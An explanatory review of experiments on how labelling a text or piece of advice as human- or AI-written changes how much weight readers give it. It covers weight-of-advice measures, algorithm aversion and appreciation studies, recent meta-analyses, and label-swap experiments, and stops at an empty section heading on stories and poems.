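# Source labels and human versus AI advice: how believed authorship changes the weight people give a text

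## What is a source label, and how is its effect measured?

A source label is a statement, shown with a text, about who or what wrote it, such as "by our medical correspondent" or "AI-generated". The label may be true or false. Readers give a text more or less weight depending on who they think wrote it, and psychologists have measured this for decades with human advisers of differing skill and standing. Now that AI models write advice, news and fiction, researchers use the same methods to compare how people treat a text when they think a person wrote it and when they think a machine did. Lawmakers also have an interest in the answer. For example, the European Union's AI Act calls for disclosure, which means telling readers that AI wrote or helped write a text.

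Suppose an AI model writes the advice "Pay off the credit card before you put money into savings," and three groups of people read it. One group sees the label "written by AI", another sees "written by a financial adviser", and the third sees no label. The true source is whoever or whatever wrote the words, so it is the same for all three groups. The believed source is whoever or whatever the reader thinks wrote them. It differs between the groups, and usually within them too, because some readers distrust the label and readers without one have to guess. Since the words are the same for everyone, any average difference beyond chance in how the groups respond to the advice comes from the label.

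Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested source labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers randomly attributed the message to an "expert AI model" or a human "policy expert", or gave it no label. Among participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, and among those who saw the human label, 89.3% believed it even though it was false. Among readers who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

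### Separating the label from the writing

A crossed design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the writing by showing a human text and an AI text each under a true label, a false label and no label. If each text appeared only under its true label, a difference in ratings could come from the writing, the label or both. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Labelled "human" | No label | Labelled "AI" |
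|---|---|---|---|
| Text by a human | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Text by an AI | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

In every column, the AI text scores 0.5 higher than the human text. But labeling a text as AI-written instead of human-written lowers its score by 0.7, so with honest labels the human text scores 0.2 higher (5.6 against 5.4). A reader who saw only the honestly labeled scores would wrongly conclude that the human wrote slightly better.

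Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial anecdote in ninety-nine styles, and the other was a version by the AI model GPT-4. Participants picked the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Testing only the true labels would have shown a near tie, which might have led a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that readers found the passages equally good and ignored the labels.

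A label's wording can tell readers more than who wrote the text. Haverals and Martin's human label named Queneau, a celebrated author, while the AI label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some of the shift may reflect literary prestige. They found the same pattern when they repeated the test with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but the judges in that test were AI models, so it is still unknown how much of the effect on people comes from Queneau's name.

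The invented table also shows why the choice of baseline matters. In either row, a text scores 0.7 lower when its label changes from "human" to "AI". The AI-label penalty is the fall in rating or use when a text is labelled as AI-written, compared with a stated baseline, so a study with only those two labels would report a penalty of 0.7. With the same data, the penalty is 0.1 and the human label adds 0.6 if the baseline is the unlabelled condition, in which readers see the same text with no statement of authorship. That looks like human favouritism, meaning that readers rate a text higher when told a human wrote it but do not lower their rating by a similar amount when told an AI did.

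Readers guess who wrote an unlabelled text, and their guesses affect the baseline rating. Suppose people rate the human text 5.6 if they believe a person wrote it and 4.9 if they believe an AI did, and nothing else matters to them. If one in seven readers who see no label assumes a human author, the unlabelled average is 5.0, as in the table, and the result looks like a human bonus. If six in seven assume a human author, the average is 5.5, and the same attitudes look like an AI penalty of 0.6 with a human bonus of only 0.1. The split between penalty and bonus therefore depends partly on what readers assume by default, so it is worth asking them, as Gallegos and colleagues did.

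The right baseline depends on the question. Gallegos and colleagues argue that an unlabelled baseline suits studies of labelling laws, since most proposals would leave human-written text without a label. A human label is the better baseline for testing whether people discount a text because they believe a machine wrote it, since both groups are then told who the author is.

### The judge-advisor experiment

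Ratings suit stories and essays. When the advice is a number, researchers can use a judge-advisor experiment to measure how far it shifts people's estimates. The participant is the "judge", and the advisor is whatever source the label names.

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked participants to guess how many people were in a photograph of a crowd and to state their confidence. The screen then showed a number, described either as coming from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or as the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, this number was always the correct count, so both groups received equally good advice. Participants were then reminded of their first guess and gave a final one. Each person did this for ten photographs, and the most accurate fifth earned a bonus.

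The usual measure of the result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 140 has moved 40% of the way to the advice, so its weight is 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, moving halfway gives 0.5, and adopting it fully gives 1. Giving the same number less weight because an algorithm or AI produced it is called algorithm aversion, and giving it more weight for that reason is called algorithm appreciation.

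Measuring a label's effect requires comparing two labelled advisors, because people tend to favour their own opinion over anyone's advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People’s Advice*, found this pattern in early experiments of this kind, and the average weight people give to advice commonly lies between 0.2 and 0.35. A person who sticks with a first guess against an algorithm's advice may therefore distrust algorithms or may just trust that guess too much. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, dealt with this by giving everyone the same advice under different labels. In one task, guessing a person's weight from a photograph, the advice was always 163 pounds, the average of 415 earlier guesses. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute the figure to either people or an algorithm.

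The formula has several weak points, beginning with its denominator. When the advice equals the first estimate the weight is undefined, and researchers drop the case, although it is one in which judge and advisor agreed perfectly. When the two are merely close, small movements produce wild values: a first estimate of 100, advice of 102 and a final answer of 105 give a weight of 2.5. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, at least if the sign survives. Bogert and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, under which someone who hears 200 and retreats from 100 to 60 would score the same 0.4 as someone who advances to 140. (They also excluded weights below −1, which suggests that they computed the signed version.)

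Many researchers count values above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, computed averages from a forecasting game with 69 players both with and without this adjustment, and with several minimum gaps between first estimate and advice. The average for advice attributed to a human expert ranged from 0.42 to 0.45, and the averages for two kinds of AI advisor barely changed. These choices could still affect comparisons between sources, because the sources differed by only 0.03 to 0.06.

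Weights also depend on how far the advice is from a person's initial estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, had students estimate distances between European capitals and then generated advice between 5% and 75% above or below each estimate. Students ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time. Weights rose steeply as the advice moved further from the estimate, then declined slowly. Students who kept their estimates after hearing near advice still became more confident that they had been right, which a weight of zero does not capture. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* similarly criticizes measures based on single best guesses for leaving out changes in how sure people are.

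An average weight may not describe how any individual responded. If ten people each move 40% of the way toward the advice, the average is 0.4, but it is also 0.4 if four adopt the advice fully and six ignore it. Real data include both kinds of response. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe distributions with three peaks, for people who ignore the advice, people who adopt it and people who land in between. They reanalysed the data of Logg and colleagues with a model that separates the choice among these three responses from how far compromisers move. The algorithm label made people more likely to adopt the advice fully, but it did not drive how far compromisers moved. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the same kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most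 common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Given this variation, it seems unfortunate that Bogert and colleagues excluded 14 participants from the crowd-counting experiment because they had always adopted the advice exactly or always ignored it.

### The size of an effect

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert a difference into Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. In Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing task, people who saw the algorithm label gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, and people who saw the human label gave it 0.30. The standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.35, or about 0.36 combined. Dividing the difference of 0.15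 by 0.36 gives a d of 0.42.

By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the scores followed bell curves, a d of 0.42 would mean that a random person from the higher group would outscore a random person from the lower group about 62% of the time. Weights of advice have three peaks and don't follow a bell curve, so d is only a rough guide for them.

### Belief in the label, and what readers then do

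These designs only work if readers notice the label and believe it. Experimenters therefore include a manipulation check, in which they ask participants who they think wrote the text. Participants often believe false labels. In *Human or machine?*, an experiment on how people correct translations, 90% of participants thought a human translation labelled as AI was machine-made, and 93% thought an AI translation labelled as human reflected a human translator's style.

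It is harder to decide whether to exclude participants who fail the check. Excluding them gives a clearer view of the effect of belief, but it partly undoes the random assignment, because people who see through a false label may be more attentive or suspicious than the rest. Gallegos and colleagues analysed their data with and without these participants. Removing 86 doubters, 57 from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group, widened the persuasive advantage of the human label from 1.04 to 1.82 points on a 100-point scale, though neither figure differed reliably from zero. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, in which every conversation partner was a chatbot, excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, then compared them with the remaining participants to check whether the exclusion could explain the label's effect. The full sample is better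 for judging a disclosure rule, because the rule would reach sceptical readers as well as trusting ones.

Studies also differ in what they measure. Researchers may ask for ratings ("how trustworthy is this text?") or intentions ("would you share it?"), or they may observe behaviour, such as a revised estimate with money at stake or the corrections someone makes to a translation. A label can affect one of these measures without affecting the others. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared an AI label with no label among 774 readers, using one rating and two stated intentions. Under the AI label, rated trustworthiness was lower by a d of 0.14, intention to act on the text was lower by 0.06, and willingness to share it was higher by 0.03. None of these differences was statistically significant.

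Asking people which source they prefer is an even riskier guide to behaviour. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets examined why two lines of research disagreed on whether feedback turns people towards human or algorithmic forecasts. They suspected that the results differed because one line had asked for preferences and the other had measured the use of advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, recorded both in the same people, who were forecasting world events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how far advice from either source persuaded them. They responded mainly to how far the advice was from their initial belief and how confident the advisor was relative to them.

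## Do people follow an algorithm's advice less than a person's?

The two best-known findings on this question seem to conflict, but both can be true because the experiments put people in different situations. In 2015, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm forecasts better than the human alternative. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported that people give the same advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

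### After people see an algorithm's mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They used application data such as test scores and interview quality to predict how well real former students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model, a formula fitted to the records of past students, predicted the same outcomes.

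The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. A third did both, and the control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for all of the next ten students. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

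Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. This also happened when the task was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and when the human alternative was another participant's forecasts. Yet the model was more accurate in every experiment, with human forecasts containing 15–29% more error in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Across the experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human forecaster perform. Of these, 83% saw the model do better, but the group as a whole was among the least likely to choose it. Even people who had seen the model do better bet on it less than people who had never seen it perform, reliably so in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. In the first experiment, betting on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with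 $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts.

Confidence ratings help explain the choice. On a five-point scale in the first experiment, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2, while those who had seen it perform gave 2.5 to 2.6. Confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7, whether or not they had seen their own, larger errors. Seeing the model perform therefore lowered people's confidence in it to about the level of their confidence in themselves. But most people who were equally confident in both chose the human forecasts. When people have to choose one or the other, a modest loss of confidence can thus lead to a large change in behaviour.

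People also greatly overestimated the model's accuracy and their own. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed about 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and would have got about 2. Participants who had watched the model gave estimates roughly half as high for both, so they still thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Even among people who believed this, 55% of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. A wish for perfect forecasts therefore can't fully explain why seeing the model made people less likely to bet on it. Another possible reason is that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which may have made human errors seem easier to correct.

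How harshly people judge an algorithm's mistakes can also depend on who they think usually makes the decision. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described mistaken decisions to 1,199 people. Participants judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's when they read that humans usually made such decisions, but the gap shrank or disappeared when they read that algorithms usually did.

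### When nobody has seen the algorithm perform

In each of the judge-advisor experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. They never learned how accurate either advisor had been.

| Task | Source named in the human label | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
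| Forecast a song's place in the *Billboard* chart | Combined guesses of 275 people | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the man's weight (student sample) | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Specialists predicted the opposite of the dating result. Logg and colleagues showed the materials to 119 academic researchers, many of them recruited through the mailing list of a society for research on judgment, and offered a chance at $100 for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected people to give 0.14 more weight to advice labeled as human, but people gave it about 0.12 less. Senior researchers predicted no better than graduate students.

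People can favour an algorithm over a person even when they can compare the two side by side. When 52 students could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, 39 chose the algorithm.

The preference for an algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. In an experiment with 403 people, 88% chose to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate instead of another participant's, but only 66% chose the algorithm's estimate over their own. The drop fits people's general tendency to favour their own opinion over advice.

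Professional forecasters were the other exception. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. Both groups guessed the man's weight and then estimated the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by a certain date. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, which made their estimates less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled human, but the online participants were more accurate when it was labelled algorithmic. Because the professionals also discounted human advice, "algorithm aversion" is the wrong name for their behaviour. The evidence on accuracy is limited, because it rests on three events,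 and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice an average weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved their estimates about halfway towards the person's and almost all the way towards the algorithm's, so they underweighted the algorithm by more.

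### Why the two results fit together

The two sets of experiments agree where they overlap. The 66% figure comes from a repeat of Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task without the practice stage. In the original experiments, people who had not watched the model also expressed more confidence in it than in human forecasters. Logg and colleagues point out that before seeing any results, Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were evenly split. They also complain, with reason, that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, when its subject was the effect of watching an algorithm err.

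The studies also measured reliance differently. Dietvorst and colleagues asked for a single choice that applied to every later forecast, while Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far people moved their estimates toward the advice. A person who loses some faith in an algorithm may abandon it when forced to choose, but might lower its weight only from 0.45 to 0.35 if allowed to compromise. This cannot be the main reason the results differ, though, because most people still chose the algorithm when Logg and colleagues asked for a choice. Seeing the algorithm make errors seems to matter more.

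Bogert and colleagues came close to testing both ideas at once in their crowd-counting experiments. In the third, half of the advice was correct and half was twice the true number, and participants had to spot the bad advice themselves. They gave bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it was attributed to a crowd of people, and more than 0.14 less when it was attributed to an algorithm. Bad advice therefore lost somewhat more weight under the algorithm label, as Dietvorst's results would predict, but the difference was small. The regression results suggest that participants still gave bad advice slightly more weight under the algorithm label than under the crowd label.

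Bogert and colleagues were mainly interested in the effect of difficulty. In the first experiment, the algorithm label added about 0.11 to the weight of advice on easy photographs and a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, each participant saw both labels on different photographs, and gave reliably more weight to the algorithm's advice only on the hard ones. The extra reliance on algorithms for hard photographs was small but consistent across all three experiments, at 0.035 to 0.038. It may not extend far beyond counting crowds, since Bogert and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found no effect of difficulty, or the opposite effect.

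### Averages across hundreds of experiments

The human advisors in the experiments by Logg and by Bogert were ordinary people or crowds of them. Researchers have used meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, to see whether the pattern extends to doctors, recruiters and financial advisers. Three large ones appeared in 2025. In all three, a negative Cohen's d means that people responded less favourably to AI than to a human.

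Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people favour AI only when it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task does not seem to need personalisation (attention to a person's particular circumstances). People favoured AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95% CI 0.17 to 0.37) and favoured humans otherwise (d = −0.50, 95% CI −0.63 to −0.37). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), a summary of the research, gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people tend to favour AI, and job interviews as one where they resist it.

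The theory implies that failing one condition is enough to produce aversion, and the data fit that reasonably well. After removing eight extreme results, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a d of −0.43 where AI seems capable but the task seems personal, −0.47 where the task is impersonal but AI seems less capable, and −0.36 where both conditions fail. Aversion was therefore no stronger when both conditions failed than when only one did. Qin and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but this did not predict when people would favour AI.

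The theory is a weaker guide to individual cases. Even where both conditions hold, 80% of true effects are expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies of this kind should still find a preference for humans. Logg's dating task also fits the theory poorly, because participants gave the algorithm more weight even though predicting one person's taste in partners would seem to call for attention to the individual. They may have cared less about personal treatment because the prediction concerned someone else.

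Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The effect varies widely across settings. The 95% prediction interval for the true effect in a new, comparable setting runs from about −1.20, a strong rejection of the AI, to 0.78, a clear preference for it.

The confidence interval around the average is much narrower, from −0.29 to −0.14, because the average is estimated from hundreds of effects. More data would narrow it further but would not make the settings more alike. About 96% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated standard deviation of 0.50, people favour AI in about a third of settings, and in somewhat more than a quarter they favour humans by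 at least half a standard deviation. A hospital or newspaper can therefore learn little from the average of −0.21 about how its own readers would respond.

Some of the variation depends on whether the human is an expert. In the same data, the average d was −0.27 when AI was compared with a human expert and 0.01 when it was compared with a non-expert. About four-fifths of the effects came from comparisons with experts. These results help explain why Logg and Bogert found algorithm appreciation despite the overall aversion, since both compared an algorithm with lay people.

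People's reluctance also depends on whether the AI advises or acts. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effects from about 119,000 people and found an average d of −0.15. Holding other study features constant, acceptance was 0.34 lower when the AI carried out decisions than when it only gave advice. More than half of the effects came from AI that acted. Similarly, in Zehnle's data, d was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 (not reliably different from zero) for AI with limited autonomy. The overall averages therefore probably overstate how reluctant people are to take advice from AI, because many of the experiments are about something else, such as whether a machine should drive a car or screen job applicants.

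Perceived ability had a large effect in Li's analysis as well. Acceptance was 0.48 higher when people thought the AI more capable than humans, although only 21 of the 287 effects came from such cases. It was also 0.36 higher when participants had an extra incentive to do well. The evidence is less clear on whether people act on their aversion more than they express it. The raw averages were close, at −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, but once Li and colleagues controlled for other features, acceptance was 0.27 lower in studies of behaviour. Qin and colleagues likewise found AI appreciation stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies that observed behaviour and those that did not.

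The meta-analyses have conflicting results for robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger AI appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were the most negative of all, though this result is based on only 13 effects. Such conflicts are a reason not to rely heavily on any single moderator, meaning a study feature associated with larger or smaller effects. Researchers did not assign these features at random across the studies, so a difference attributed to robots could come from the tasks the robots performed.

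### Change over time and between countries

Aversion to algorithms seems to have shrunk. Zehnle and colleagues report that it approaches zero in the most recent years, especially for judgments of competence. The table gives average d by year of publication. The data end in 2023, and the earliest periods contain few effects.

| Published | All responses | Judgments, such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
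|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

By the last period, people on average rated AI as highly as humans on competence, but they still felt slightly worse about it and used it slightly less. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by 0.02 a year after accounting for differences in the AI, the task and the participants. At that pace, an average of −0.15 would reach zero in seven or eight years, though the pace could change.

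Neither analysis can show that the same people became more receptive to the same advice. AI improved over these years, and researchers changed what they tested. Changing norms may also have contributed. If people forgive algorithms more readily where algorithms normally make the decisions, as Tariq and colleagues found, aversion should fade as AI becomes common.

Zehnle and colleagues also argue that aversion is partly a product of artificial experiments, because effects shrink as studies become more realistic. Their separate comparisons support this only weakly. The average effect was smaller with real incentives (−0.16) than without (−0.22), but larger in field settings (−0.25) than elsewhere (−0.21), and neither difference is reliable.

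Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.19 higher in the United States, Canada and Britain than in other countries. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation where unemployment was low, and more aversion where education levels and internet use were high. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, suggested to MIT that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it. That is plausible, but comparing countries cannot establish it, because countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways. Zehnle's data show no reliable difference between America, Europe and Asia, but 42% of the effects in the data have no region recorded.

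### Current chatbots

These averages come mostly from studies of older technology. The newest articles in Qin's collection date from 2022, and in many of the experiments the "AI" was a short description of an algorithm that participants never used. People who ask a chatbot for advice today can read its reasoning and argue with it.

Recent experiments have found little evidence of a general aversion to algorithms' advice. In a preregistered online experiment, Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about the source. Participants did not systematically favour answers from humans. Seeing good answers can also reduce reluctance. Knowledge at Wharton describes studies from 2023 and 2025 in which 72% of one group said they would not prefer an AI's response, compared with 53% of a group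 that saw the answers along with their sources. Dietvorst's participants became warier of an algorithm after watching it perform, but they had seen it miss known targets, whereas someone reading a fluent answer to an open question may see no apparent error.

There is less data on how much weight people give advice. In the forecasting game by Liu and Sinchaisri, players gave a personal AI's advice an average weight of 0.41, slightly less than they gave a human expert's. A second method, which fitted one weight for each source across all players, gave 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert, and 0.65 for a company's AI. The 95% interval for the company's AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79, which includes 0.55, so the game does not show that players trusted it more.

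In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested advice given in live conversation. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no advice. The researchers truthfully told those with an advisor whether it was a chatbot or a person. People rated the chatbot as much more rational (d = 0.98) and trustworthy (d = 0.92) than the human advisors, and its advice as much more convincing (d = 0.91). But they chose to give an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically reliable.

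The ratings do not isolate the effect of believed authorship, because the advice itself differed. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors, and was much more likely to give reasons for its recommendations. Everyone who talked to the chatbot knew it was one, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they were talking to a person. The main results stayed the same when Maier and colleagues excluded those who did not.

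The donations are also a limited test of whose advice people follow. When advisors suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for the humans, so participants who followed either would have donated nearly the same amount. Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Babin and Chauhan with the opposite result. In economic games, people preferred human advice and acted more generously after receiving it.

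## Do readers mark AI text down, or human text up?

People often rate the same text higher when they think a person wrote it than when they think an AI did. Readers may be marking AI text down, marking human text up, or both, and telling these apart requires a comparison with unlabelled text. The best-known study to make that comparison concluded that readers favour human text but do not mark AI text down. Its data support the claim that readers favour human text better than the claim that they don't penalise AI text. Most other experiments have measured the gap without separating the two effects.

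### Advertising copy by experts and GPT-4

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, recruited ten professional writers from a large consulting firm to write advertisements for five products, such as an air fryer and an electric bike, and persuasive messages for five campaigns, such as recycling and hand-washing. Each text had to be under 100 words. Every writer wrote one text without AI, then another after receiving GPT-4's version, which they could edit or use for ideas. GPT-4 wrote all ten texts alone, and wrote them again with an expert's version to work from.

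The researchers randomly divided 1,203 online participants into three groups. They told the first group nothing about humans or AI. They told the second group about the four methods used to produce the texts, but not which method produced the ones they read. The third group learned about the four methods and also saw the method named with each text. Each participant rated ten texts produced by the same method, so about 100 people rated each combination of method and information. They rated their satisfaction with each text from 1 to 7 and said how much of an imaginary $1,000 budget they would pay to use it.

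The table compares people who saw a label naming the method with people who were told nothing about it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect.

| Who produced the text | Satisfaction, no label | Change in satisfaction with label | Change in willingness to pay with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.93 | +0.09 (p = 0.003) | +20% |
| Human expert, after seeing GPT-4's version | 4.95 | 0.00 (p = 0.91) | +11% |
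| GPT-4, after receiving an expert's version | 5.23 | +0.08 (p = 0.12) | +13% |
| GPT-4 | 5.29 | −0.05 (p = 0.35) | −1% |

Without labels, people preferred GPT-4's copy to the experts' copy. They also offered more for it, typically about $125 compared with $100. Labels narrowed the gap in satisfaction from 0.36 to about 0.22 and nearly closed the gap in price. Only the label naming a human expert working alone had a statistically significant effect on either measure. (Zhang and Gosline analysed the offers on a logarithmic scale, on which this label added 0.18, or about 20%.)

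They also considered whether the expert label worked as a "quality prime", meaning that people enjoy a text more when they expect it to be good. Earlier researchers had found that a poem seems better under a famous poet's name. The participants who knew about the four methods, but not which one they were reading, provided a test. They had read that the humans came from one of the world's best consulting firms and that the AI was state of the art. If knowing that the authors were competent were enough to raise ratings, these participants should have been more satisfied than those who knew nothing. They were less satisfied with the experts' copy, at 4.80 compared with 4.93, and offered about the same amount for it. (The article prints the fall as 0.013, but its own averages imply 0.13.)

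This check rules out only a general boost from hearing that the authors were competent. Participants who saw the expert label learned that a professional had written the specific text in front of them, so they may have favored it because a professional wrote it, not because a human did. Participants in the check who heard that the authors were skilled also heard that one of them might be an AI, and suspicion of AI could have cancelled out any boost from hearing about the authors' skill.

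### How strong is the case for a bonus without a penalty?

A significant effect of one label and a non-significant effect of another do not show that the two effects differ. In the table, naming GPT-4 working from an expert's version raised satisfaction by 0.08 and naming the expert alone raised it by 0.09, but only the second effect was statistically significant. With effects this close, it would be odd to conclude that readers favour the expert but are indifferent to the combination.

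Zhang and Gosline estimated each label's effect separately. The article reports no direct test of whether the human bonus exceeds the AI penalty, but its figures allow a rough one. For satisfaction, the bonus is larger by 0.04 points, with a standard error (typical chance error) of about 0.06, so the data cannot show which effect is larger. They are also compatible with an AI penalty of 0.15 points, which would exceed the estimated human bonus. The willingness-to-pay results better support a larger human bonus, which exceeds the penalty by about 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of roughly 0.07.

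These standard errors may be too small. Zhang and Gosline's comparison of the unlabelled texts implies a standard error of about 0.064 for the difference in satisfaction between two groups. The implied standard error for the expert label's effect is only 0.030, even though this also compares two groups of about 100 people. With the larger figure, the label's effect on satisfaction would no longer be significant, and its effect on willingness to pay would be borderline. Even the larger figure seems to have been calculated as if ten ratings by one person came from ten people.

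One result suggests that readers mark AI text down. On a 7-point scale, GPT-4's campaign messages scored 5.07 for persuasiveness among people who had heard nothing about AI, but 4.88 among people who knew GPT-4 had written them (p = 0.03). The score was 4.81 among people who knew only that AI might be involved, so knowing it was possible seems to have lowered ratings as much as knowing it for certain. This was the only significant sign of aversion among many comparisons, so it could be a fluke, but readers were also less satisfied with the experts' copy when they learned that AI might have written it.

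The design also limits the conclusion because the researchers avoided deception, so the human label appeared only on human text and the AI label only on AI text. GPT-4's copy already scored higher, and a label may raise ratings less when readers already like the text. To rule this out, researchers need to put both labels on the same text.

### Experiments that swap the labels

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed online workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI model, with no labels, true labels or swapped labels. The workers made 16,200 choices about which introduction to an encyclopedia article was more readable, which summary of a news story was clearer and more relevant, or which paragraph argued better for a position. The table gives the share of choices that went to the human-written text, whatever its label, and adds the equivalent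 results from Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style.

| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Fall from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 points |

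Zhu and colleagues summarise their result as a preference of "over 30%" for text labelled human, a figure that is easy to misread. For the encyclopedia introductions, true labels raised the human text's share from 48.8% to 64.8%, a rise of 16 percentage points, or 33% of the starting share. The difference is about 30 points only when true labels are compared with swapped ones.

In the experiment, readers chose the introduction labelled as human 64.8% of the time when a person had written it and 68.4% when an AI had, so the label mattered whoever wrote the text. But readers had to choose between two texts, so the results can't show whether the human label made one more attractive or the AI label made the other less so. The unlabelled condition doesn't help, because the other two conditions each use both labels at once.

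Forced choices can also make a weak preference look strong. If two summaries seem equally good, a reader with a slight preference for human work may choose the human-labelled one every time. That could explain why the label changed so many choices here but changed ratings so little in Zhang and Gosline's experiment. The workers may also have relied on the labels to save effort, as they earned 42 to 60 cents for a task that typically took three or four minutes.

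### Stories and poems

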